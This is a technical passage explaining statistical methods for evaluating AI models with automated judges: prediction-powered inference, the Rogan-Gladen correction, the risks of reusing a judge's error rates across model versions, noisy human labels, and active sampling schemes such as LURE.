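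In a safety test, the judge has to be more accurate than one might expect. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a rule that passes everything agrees with the human labels 99% of the time. If a judge agrees with the labels no more often than that rule, and flags harmful outputs at least somewhat more often than harmless ones, it can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In the running example, 94% of outputs are harmless, so the same rule would agree with the reviewers 94% of the time. The judge agrees with them 95% of the time, and 400 labels combined with its verdicts give the same precision as 1.7 times as many labels without a judge.

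Savings in practice are usually below the theoretical limit. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. The limit depends on the judge's ability relative to the model's, so better judges do not remove it if the models under test improve as quickly. The relevant ability is grading, and a judge that has a reference answer or can run code may grade a model more accurately than it could answer the same questions.

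### What goes wrong with very few labels

The guarantee that tuned PPI is never worse than using the labels alone holds only in large samples. Arawjo cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that PPI can do worse when there are very few labels. One reason is that the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds noise and can introduce a small bias.

For normally distributed scores and unlimited judge scores, the cost of estimating λ can be worked out exactly. If the evaluator estimates it entirely from the n labelled outputs, the variance is

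[ Var(y)/n ] × (1 − ρ²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

The judge therefore helps only if ρ² is above 1/(n − 2), which is 0.08 with 15 labels and 0.0025 with 400. With few labels, a poor judge can make the estimate less precise, but the loss is modest if the scores are roughly normal.

Rare failures cause a more serious problem. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of outputs and the reviewers label only 30. In 21% of such samples, the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled outputs. The estimated variance of y − f is then zero, and untuned PPI gives the judge's uncorrected 8% with an interval of 7.5% to 8.5%. This is the same misleading interval as from the judge alone, but the correction appears to justify it. Tuning doesn't help, because a judge with no observed mistakes gets a weight close to 1. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, which happens 16% of the time when the true rate is 6%, the estimated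 covariance and λ are both zero. Tuned PPI then gives the same [0, 0] interval as the normal method without a judge.

When a judge appears perfect, Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled set, one false alarm and one miss. They leave the judge's estimated bias at zero but add uncertainty to the correction. In the example with 30 labels, they widen untuned PPI's interval to about 8.7 points on each side. That width seems sensible, but he has not yet added the adjustment to evalstats or reported tests of it.

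Arawjo has tested a different remedy for noisy weights. The evalstats software pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable value and includes λ's uncertainty in the standard error. This can reduce power by a few percentage points when the judge is very good. The software also does not report PPI results with fewer than 15 labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each system. Even 30 is too few when failures are rare, because the labelled sample needs to contain enough of the judge's errors.

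Changing how the interval is calculated helps less. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a bootstrap version of PPI, which is useful for metrics without a simple variance formula. Its intervals are about as wide as those from ordinary PPI, and like any bootstrap, it can't produce a judge error that is missing from the sample.

### Clustered outputs and uneven judges

A judge may make the same mistake on every paraphrase of a prompt, so its errors can be clustered, as a model's can. If each template in the running example produced ten outputs, and the errors remaining after the correction had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8 and the standard error of tuned PPI would rise from 0.91 to about 1.5 points.

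The simplest solution is to draw whole templates at random for labelling, average the labels and judge scores within each template, and apply PPI to these averages. If the templates are the same size, the formulas stay the same and n becomes the number of labelled templates. Divekar counts queries for the same reason, although his reviewers label individual search results.

If the reviewers label a few outputs from every template instead, the labelled and unlabelled parts of the estimate are no longer independent. The evaluator then has to add up each template's contributions to the estimate, from both labelled and unlabelled outputs, and calculate the variance from those totals. Tuning can also be done at more than one level. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), which analyses messages written by residents, allows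 one weight for messages, another for residents, or both.

A judge can also be reliable on some kinds of output and useless on others, for example if it handles English well but not Swahili. A single λ is then a compromise between them. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the predictions contain useful information but have zero correlation with the truth overall, so the best λ is zero. Using the predictions only where they are informative reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate remains unbiased because Xu and Sun apply the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled data.

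That 16% comes from a constructed example whose filter was chosen with knowledge of the true distribution. In a real evaluation, the team also has to use the labels to find where the judge is reliable, which is difficult with only a few dozen. If the team already knows which languages or topics its judge is unreliable on, it can calculate a separate PPI estimate for each group and average them, weighted by group size, provided every group has enough labels.

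### Comparing two systems with a judge

To compare two systems on the same items, the evaluator replaces y with the difference between the systems' labels and f with the difference between their judge scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when judge scores far outnumber labels, the share of labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between these two differences. For example, if the squared correlation is 0.4, the evaluator needs about 40% fewer labels.

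When two systems answer the same questions, the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human label differences can be much lower than the squared correlation for each system separately. A judge may notice that answers to hard questions tend to be worse, which raises its correlation with the labels for both systems. But taking the difference between the two systems' scores on each question removes most of this shared effect of difficulty. An evaluator should therefore check how well the judge predicts the label differences before relying on it for a comparison.

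Pairing was also generally more precise when Gao and colleagues applied PPI to six datasets of machine translations. For small samples, they offer a permutation test that doesn't require a normal approximation but assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. That assumption is doubtful when one system fails only occasionally.

Researchers often skip the correction and run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores after reporting that it agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo simulated this practice by comparing equally good systems, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The simulated judges had various biases and amounts of random noise. For ratings from 1 to 5, false alarms were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate fell to the intended 5% only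 when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced false alarms, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81.

A judge that correlates better with true quality can produce more false findings if its bias stays the same, because there is less noise to mask the bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, their outputs vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's bias adds 0.2 to one system's scores. The evaluator tests 200 separate outputs from each. If the judge's random noise has a standard deviation of 2, its correlation with true quality is about 0.45, and the test finds a false difference about 15% of the time. If the noise falls to 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.96 and the rate of false alarms to 48%. The exact rates in Arawjo's simulations also depend on the biases he chose, so they don't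 show how often published findings are wrong.

He then tested PPI versions of nine common statistical tests in 2,046 scenarios each, with 200 simulations per scenario. False alarms stayed close to 5%, even when several judge biases occurred together. The tests did less well when the labelled outputs were not a random sample. In a separate check of the whole package using more than 700,000 simulated analyses, coverage was close to the intended 95%. In comparisons of three groups, PPI detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often than tests that used the labels alone.

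Arawjo also tried the method on 860 real student essays about four topics. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models agreed with the raters reasonably well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. But in an ordinary test, the panel's scores differed highly significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the panel overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. After the PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

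He repeated the correction with 300 random choices of the 30 labelled essays per topic, and the corrected overall test found a difference in 5.0% of them. All 300 draws come from the same essays and judges, so this is only one real case of a false result caused by a judge. In the draw with a kappa of 0.66, adding the judge panel made the 30 labels per topic as informative as about 47 labels alone.

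## Can a judge's error rates be measured once and reused?

PPI needs human labels on the outputs of the model under test, so a developer who releases a new version every month has to pay reviewers every month. It would be cheaper to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every later model. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The formula works if the judge has the same error rates on every model, but in the studies that have checked, the rates often differ between models.

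### From the flag rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true rate of harmful outputs and p the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a harmful output with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and a harmless one with a probability of one minus its specificity. Therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

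The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often.

In the running example, the judge flags 20 of the 24 outputs that reviewers labelled harmful and passes 360 of the 376 they labelled harmless. Its sensitivity is 83.3%, its specificity is 95.7% and J is 0.79. It flags 8% of the 10,000 unlabelled outputs, so the estimated rate of harmful outputs is (0.08 − 0.043)/0.79, or 4.7%.

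The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and the standard error has to include their uncertainty. With m₁ labelled harmful outputs, m₀ labelled harmless ones and U unlabelled outputs, it is approximately

SE = (1/J) × √[ p(1 − p)/U + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ]

This gives a standard error of 1.38 percentage points and a 95% interval from 2.0% to 7.4%. An evaluator who treated the error rates as known would keep only the first term under the root and report a standard error of 0.34 points. Uncertainty in the specificity contributes 83% of the variance, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all the harmless outputs, which are most of the total.

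The variance grows as 1/J² because the correction divides by J. The flag rate rises by J points when the true rate rises by one point, and dividing by J undoes this but also magnifies the sampling errors. A J of 0.2 would multiply those errors by five and their variance by 25.

### The price of dividing by J

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows by algebra that Rogan-Gladen is PPI with the weight λ fixed at 1/J. In the running example, PPI with this weight gives 6% + (8% − 9%)/0.79, which is again 4.7%. The best weight for these data is 0.52, which gives a standard error of 0.91 points. Untuned PPI uses a weight of 1 and has a standard error of 1.14 points, while Rogan-Gladen uses 1.26 and has a standard error of 1.38 points. Rogan-Gladen is therefore less precise here than the 400 labels alone, which have a standard error of 1.19 points.

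With a weak judge the difference is much larger. Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 outputs, of which people had labelled 1% to 10%. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. The researchers also compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models using real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Two judges predicted the votes, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Tuned PPI gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to the intended coverage. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered 76 to 96 points of the 100-point range.

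Even with a good judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be less precise than simply averaging the same number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate can be more precise only when J is above about 0.71 and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the paper's condition for greater precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Tuned PPI is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who has a fresh random sample of labels, while Rogan-Gladen can work without one.

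### The assumption that permits reuse

Rogan-Gladen uses the labelled outputs only to measure the judge's error rates. The rate of harm among those outputs does not enter the formula, so they can come from an older model that was more or less harmful than the new one. However, the judge's chance of flagging a truly harmful output must be the same for both models, and so must its chance of flagging a truly harmless one.

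Suppose next month's model gives harmful answers 12% of the time and the judge's error rates don't change. The judge will flag 13.7% of the new outputs. With last month's labels, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 12%. Untuned PPI gives 10.7% and tuned PPI gives 8.5%, because both PPI methods treat the old labels as a random sample of the new outputs.

Lee and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. In their simulation, the tested model's true accuracy was 50%, and the accuracy in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen was unbiased in every case, while PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. If a team measured the error rates once on a very large labelled set, it could evaluate every later model without new labels, with a standard error approaching 0.34 points in the running example.

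The simulated judge had constant error rates by design, so the simulation shows what follows from that assumption but doesn't test whether it is true. Lee and colleagues also tested their intervals on real Chatbot Arena votes for six models. They used a version of the formula that adds a few invented successes and failures to each count, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does, and coverage was between 95% and 99%. But they measured the judge's errors separately for each model, on a random tenth of that model's comparisons. The results are therefore good evidence for the interval formula, but they don't show whether error rates measured on one model can be reused for another.

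### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Suppose two versions of a chat model both produce harmful outputs 6% of the time. The new version discusses dangerous topics more openly, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 4.3% to 8%. The judge then flags 9.0% of the old version's outputs and 12.5% of the new version's. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old error rates, gives 6% for the old version and 10.5% for the new one. The raw flag rates differ by 3.5 points and the corrected rates by 4.5 points, although the true difference is zero.

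Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general formula. When an evaluator applies the old version's error rates to the new version, the error in the new estimate is

[ θ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (change in false-alarm rate) ] / J

where θ is the new version's true rate and J belongs to the old version. The correction removes the shrinkage that a weak judge causes, but it magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. If two versions are nearly equal, there is little shrinkage to remove and the corrected comparison can be worse than the raw one.

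Fiedler simulated this for two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model, the shared correction became more biased as J for the other model rose. When the other model's J was 0.6, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw judge scores. PPI with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95%.

The same thing happened on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. A team might do this if it had already labelled an older model's outputs and wanted to evaluate a new one. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points,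 with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction and PPI used the same number of labels.

| Subject | True lead | Judge alone | Shared correction | Model-specific PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
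| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, the judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, which alone lowered Gemma's judged score by about 18 points relative to Qwen's. Gemma's real lead of 4.8 points could raise it by only about 2, because J for Qwen was 0.38. The raw difference in judged scores, −12.7 points, therefore already had the wrong sign. A shared correction can't fix the sign, because it uses the same specificity for both models, which cancels in the difference. It only divides the raw difference by J, giving about −33 points. The interval lies far from zero because it covers uncertainty about J for Qwen but not the possibility that Gemma has a different J.

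Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but Rogan-Gladen then gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. J for Gemma was only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Model-specific PPI gave the right sign, but its interval also missed the true lead. Since PPI is unbiased when the labels are a random sample, an unlucky division of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets seems the most likely explanation for its miss. All these results come from one such random division, which can't show how often the intervals miss.

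Li found similar problems in a study of 20 pairs of older and newer versions of a coding agent on 250 programming tasks. Running each project's tests showed whether a solution worked. All three judges had error rates that depended on the agent, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. Reusing a judge's error rates from the older version raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase is probably noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction also divides by J. Judges accepted failed solutions more often when they came from more capable agents. If this pattern is general, judges will tend to exaggerate progress between versions. Li's study is a single-author preprint, and its follow-up on a second agent used the same 250 tasks.

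Safety judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on those of other models and defences.

### Checking before reuse

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A low J is a reason for caution about any corrected estimate. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend.

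A shared correction can still fail when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. This happened in mathematics and engineering, where the shared correction gave a confident but wrong answer. One reason is that J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge can be more lenient towards one model and have the same J for both. Suppose J is 0.5 for both models, but sensitivity is 10 points higher and specificity 10 points lower for one of them. The shared correction then overstates that model's accuracy by 20 points. In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large's specificity clearly differed between the models in engineering (by 16 points), as did its sensitivity in mathematics (by 6 points). Comparing the two error rates separately would have revealed these differences.

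Such checks need labels on the new model's outputs, which reuse was supposed to avoid. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes labelling some of the new outputs and testing whether the corrected judge scores are right on average. But a small check can easily miss a serious problem. In the example of the more open chat model, a check with 100 new labels would detect the higher false-alarm rate only about one time in four. An evaluator who has labels for a random sample of the new model's outputs can also use them in PPI, which assumes nothing about the judge's errors.

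### Bounds on the error rates

An evaluator who is unwilling to assume exact error rates might still assume a range for each. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is between 75% and 90% and its false-alarm rate is between 3% and 5%. A flag rate of 8% then implies a true rate between 3.5% and 6.9%. Scoring more outputs can't narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The same calculation can be used for any model on which the judge's error rates fall within the assumed bounds.

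*Constrained maximum likelihood* combines human labels with bounds on the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, look for the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed counts most probable, keeping the last two within set intervals. In their experiments, they calculated these as 75% Bayesian intervals from the same human labels used for the estimate, so the bounds need not come from outside knowledge. In the running example, the intervals are about 72% to 89% for sensitivity and 3.3% to 5.7% for the false-alarm rate. The unconstrained solution already lies inside both, so the estimate is 5.5% with or without the bounds, the same as with tuned PPI.

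The bounds matter more when labels are scarce. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group reduced it by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues don't guarantee coverage. Their theory covers error rates fixed at a single value and shows that a wrong value causes a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, mistakes in the false-alarm rate matter more than mistakes in sensitivity. At a true failure rate of 6%, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate causes about 16 times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity. The method also needs labelled outputs from the model under test, so it doesn't solve the problem of reuse.

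*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit. Its method estimates the judge's error rates from human labels and uses them to convert that limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. Suppose the developer must show that fewer than 10% of outputs are harmful. If exactly 10% were harmful, the judge in the running example would flag about 12.2%. The method subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty in both error rates, and certifies the model if the judge flags fewer than 10.1%. The judge flags 8%, so the model passes. Adding external bounds on the error rates is optional but can make the test more powerful.

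If a model exceeds the limit, the test should certify it at most 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled outputs of each kind. With 24 harmful outputs, that error may not be negligible, and they acknowledge that the normal approximation can fail when failures are rare. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the false certification rate stayed at or below 5%. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the models that were within the limit. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a better judge.

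### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers don't disagree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. If the labels contain mistakes, a 95% interval has 95% coverage for the rate these reviewers would report if they labelled every output, but its coverage of the true rate may be much lower.

If reviewers miss one harmful output in five, a true rate of 7.5% appears as 6%, and even a perfect judge looks unreliable. The judge correctly flags 7.5% of outputs, but comparing its verdicts with the reviewers' labels gives it an apparent false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then lowers the accurate 7.5% to 6%, as does PPI on average. If the judge and the reviewers overlook the same kinds of harm, their agreement will make the judge look more accurate than it is, and nothing in the data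 will reveal the problem.

A team can use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct for reviewers' errors if it knows their error rates, for example from a smaller set that experts examined more carefully. If reviewers miss one harmful output in five and raise no false alarms, the team divides the tuned PPI estimate of 5.5% by 0.8, which gives 6.8%, with an interval from 4.6% to 9.1%. This interval treats the reviewers' error rates as exact, so it is still too narrow if those rates come from a small sample.

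Sometimes there is no agreed correct label against which to measure reviewers' errors. Suppose everyone considers 4% of outputs harmful, 40% of people consider another 10% harmful, and nobody objects to the rest. With one randomly chosen reviewer per output, the expected harm rate is 8%. With a majority vote of three it is 7.5%, and with a very large panel it approaches 4%. Each is a legitimate estimand, and an interval for one may not contain the others. The evaluator therefore has to report how many people labelled each output and how their votes became a label. If the same few people labelled everything, the interval also doesn't account for the possibility that other reviewers would have judged differently.

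## What if the choice of the next prompt or label depends on earlier results?

In *adaptive selection*, the evaluator chooses the next item or label based on earlier results. This can save many labels, since reviewers usually have a good idea of where a model fails after the first few hundred. However, it can also bias the plain average and invalidate its usual standard error. The evaluator can correct both problems by making every choice with a random number generator and recording the probabilities.

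### Why the plain average is biased

Suppose half of the 10,400 outputs in the opening example are about chemistry and half are about medicine. If 10% of the chemistry outputs and 2% of the medical ones are harmful, the overall rate is 6%. The reviewers label 100 random outputs on each topic, then label 200 more from whichever topic had more harmful outputs in that sample. This is nearly always chemistry, so 300 of the 400 labels come from that topic and the plain average of the labels is about 8%.

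Calculating a rate for each topic and averaging the two removes most of this bias, but each topic's rate can also be biased. Suppose 10% of the outputs on a topic are harmful. A reviewer labels one output, then labels a second if the first is harmful or moves to another topic if it is harmless. The topic's observed rate is 0% nine times out of ten and otherwise 50% or 100%, so its expected value is 5.5% instead of 10%. The estimate is too low because a second label usually lowers the rate after a harmful first result, but there is no second label that could raise it after a harmless one. With hundreds of labels per topic, the same effect causes a much smaller bias.

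### Weighting by the recorded probabilities

Suppose the evaluator draws one output at each step, and an output can be drawn more than once. Write q for the probability of drawing a particular output at that step, which may depend on everything seen so far. If the drawn output has the score s, the step contributes the term

φ = s / (N × q)

This is inverse-probability weighting, one draw at a time. Given all earlier results, the expected value of φ is

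Σ q × s/(N × q) = Σ s/N

As in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the probabilities cancel and leave the true rate, so the average of the terms is unbiased no matter how the evaluator chose those probabilities.

In the example, suppose each draw after the first 200 labels comes from chemistry with probability 80% and from medicine with probability 20%. A harmful chemistry output then counts as 0.625 and a harmful medical one as 2.5. The expected term is 0.8 × 10% × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2% × 2.5, or 6%. If misleading early labels had led the reviewers to draw from medicine with probability 80% instead, the expected term would still be 6%. As before, no probability may be zero, so the reviewers can't send every draw to chemistry.

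The terms are not independent, since earlier results influence later probabilities, but each term's difference from the true rate is zero on average given the past. The running total of these differences is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game, in which no betting strategy changes the expected gain. The differences are uncorrelated, so their variances add. By the *martingale central limit theorem*, their average is approximately normal in large samples if the average variance of the terms approaches a fixed value and no single term dominates the total. The 95% interval is then the average term plus or minus 1.96 times the terms' standard deviation divided by √n, as long as the evaluator fixed the number of draws in advance.

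An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 200 draws, favouring chemistry gives a standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 1.68 for uniform sampling, but favouring medicine by mistake gives 2.53 points.

### Active inference

An evaluator with an automated judge can do better by choosing labels according to where the judge is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, call this active inference. As before, f is the judge's prediction, y the label and π the selection probability. Let ξ be 1 if reviewers label the output and 0 if they don't. The estimate is

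estimate = (1/N) × Σ [ f + (y − f) × ξ/π ]

Every output contributes its prediction f, and each labelled output also contributes its residual, y − f, divided by its selection probability π. An output is labelled with probability π, so the residual term averages π × (y − f)/π = y − f, and the output's expected contribution is f + (y − f) = y. When all selection probabilities are equal, this method is untuned PPI.

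For the rate among the N existing outputs, the variance is

Var = (1/N²) × Σ r² × (1/π − 1)

where r² is the expected squared residual of an output. For the superpopulation, the evaluator adds Var(y)/N. The best rule minimises Σ r²/π for a fixed total number of labels. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another makes no difference, so r²/π² must be the same for all outputs. The best π is therefore proportional to r, the typical size of the residual. This is Neyman allocation applied to individual outputs, with the judge's errors in place of the scores.

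Suppose a judge gives 0/1 verdicts on 10,000 outputs. It has high confidence in 9,000 of its verdicts, of which 1% are wrong, and low confidence in the other 1,000, of which 25% are wrong. The typical residuals are √0.01 = 0.1 and √0.25 = 0.5, so a low-confidence output should be five times as likely to get a label as a high-confidence one. The table shows the results of several labelling rules that each use 400 labels on average.

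| Labelling rule | Chance of a label, sure outputs | Chance of a label, unsure outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.90 points |
| Proportional to r (best) | 2.9% | 14.3% | 0.68 points |
| Proportional to the error rate, r² | 1.2% | 29.4% | 0.90 points |
| Overconfident judge | 0.7% | 33.9% | 1.17 points |
| Overconfident judge, half uniform | 2.3% | 18.9% | 0.69 points |

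With the best rule, 400 labels give as precise an estimate as about 690 random labels combined with the same judge. Labelling in proportion to the judge's error rate, without taking the square root, loses this advantage. It gives exactly the same variance as uniform sampling, because r²/π is then the same for every output. Zrnic and Candès use the error rate for yes/no labels, but they mix the resulting probabilities with uniform ones. In this example, an equal mixture brings the standard error back down to 0.68 points.

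The method also works if the judge learns from the labels as they arrive. The evaluator goes through the outputs in a fixed order and decides at random whether to label each one. The predictions and labelling probabilities used at each step depend only on earlier results. Each term again has the right mean given those results, so the martingale argument applies.

Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels that a classical analysis needs. This saving comes from both using predictions and choosing well which items to label. They measured it on public opinion, census and protein data, not on AI evaluations.

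### Why small probabilities are dangerous

The overconfident judge in the table has the same error rates as before, but its confidence scores imply an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 on the 9,000 high-confidence outputs. Reviewers therefore label only about 61 of those outputs, and each error they find counts 147 times. The standard error rises to 1.17 points, which is higher than with uniform sampling.

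The interval is even less reliable than this standard error suggests. The judge mislabels 90 of the outputs it classifies with high confidence, and in 54% of samples the reviewers label none of those 90. In those samples, the estimated standard error is about 0.22 points. If all 90 are harmful outputs that the judge labelled harmless, the estimate in those samples is 0.9 points too low on average, and the interval nearly always excludes the true rate. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in less than half of all samples, even though the estimator is unbiased.

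Mixing the rule with uniform sampling limits the damage:

π(mixed) = (1 − τ) × π + τ × n/N

With τ = 0.5, no label can count more than twice as much as it would in a uniform sample. In the example, this lowers the standard error to 0.69 points, almost as low as with the best rule. Zrnic and Candès default to τ = 0.5 when the judge learns during labelling. Otherwise, they tune τ on earlier data if they have any.

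Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture more systematically by defining a path of rules from the active one to the uniform one and picking the point with the lowest estimated variance. The estimated error sizes may be wrong, so they can also minimise the highest variance that would result if those estimates were off by a limited amount. The less reliable the estimates, the closer the rule moves to uniform sampling. They recommend a geometric path, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. Halfway along this path, a rule based on error rates becomes a rule based on their square roots, which may help explain why the geometric path did best of the three they compared.

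Li and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the robust estimate is never less precise than one from active or uniform sampling, provided the evaluator accurately estimates the best point on the path between the two. On survey data with a poorly trained predictor, ordinary active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, while the robust version did better than both. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and ordinary active sampling often gave wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how much error in the estimates the evaluator allows for.

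Selecting items by the model's own uncertainty can work even less well. In *Generative Active Testing* (2026), Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues estimated the performance of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of medical and science questions. They turned each question into a statement that the model had to judge true or false. Selecting statements by *entropy*, which is highest when the model considers both answers equally likely, nearly doubled the average estimation error compared with random selection. The best of nine selection rules reduced the error by about 40%, but it was identified as the best on the same data, so its gain would probably be smaller on a new dataset.

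Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say their best rule gives less weight to statements on which the model is deceptively confident. But the formula as printed gives the highest scores to the statements on which the model is most confident. Its scores are never below 0.69, which helps prevent very small selection probabilities. The experiment therefore seems to be evidence against neglecting confident answers.

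### Active testing and the LURE weights

The estimator based on φ allows the same output to be drawn twice, which wastes effort if the evaluator labels a large share of the outputs. *Active testing* avoids this by drawing without replacement. A surrogate model that takes less compute to run predicts the tested model's loss on each unlabelled item, and the evaluator is more likely to label items with a high predicted loss. The selection probabilities cover only the remaining items, so the weights have to change at each step.

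The *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2021, has such weights. If the evaluator labels M of N items, and q is the probability of the item drawn at step m among those still unlabelled, the item's score gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ]

The estimate is the sum of the weighted scores divided by M. There are N − m + 1 unlabelled items before step m, so if all are equally likely to be chosen, the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An item that was more likely than average to be chosen gets a weight below 1. If the evaluator labels every item, N − M is zero, so all the weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

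We can check the formula with three outputs, one of them harmful, of which reviewers label two. At each step, the harmful output is twice as likely to be drawn as any other that remains, so its probability is 1/2 at the first step and, if not yet drawn, 2/3 at the second. It therefore enters the sample with probability 5/6, and the plain average of the two labels has an expected value of 41.7%, compared with a true rate of 33.3%. The harmful output's LURE weight is 0.833 if it is drawn first and 0.75 if it is drawn second. The LURE estimate is half that weight, so it is 41.7% with probability 1/2, 37.5% with probability 1/3 and 0% otherwise, which gives an expected value of 33.3%.

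Active testing used to require retraining the surrogate after each batch of labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a language model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and not updating it afterwards. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked well for testing a 70-billion-parameter one, and it could choose the items without using the larger model's answers.

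They estimated the average logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Across four text-classification datasets and up to 400 labels, the typical squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching the error of random sampling would take roughly a third fewer labels.

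The method failed in one case, when the larger model was both the surrogate and the model under test on a set of film reviews. Many labels in the dataset were wrong, including 75% of those for the 45 reviews on which the model's loss was highest. A good surrogate predicts little loss on a mislabelled review, so the method rarely selects one, and when one is selected, its very large loss gets a very large weight. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem, but an evaluator who is still collecting labels can't do this in advance.

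Berrada and colleagues also provide a bootstrap interval for the squared error of the estimate, meant to show whether active testing is working. They report that these 95% intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time, or about 94% in most runs after the first 100 labels. Readers could easily mistake the interval for an error bar on the model's performance, but these figures don't show how often an interval for the model's loss would contain the true loss.

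### Factorized Active Querying

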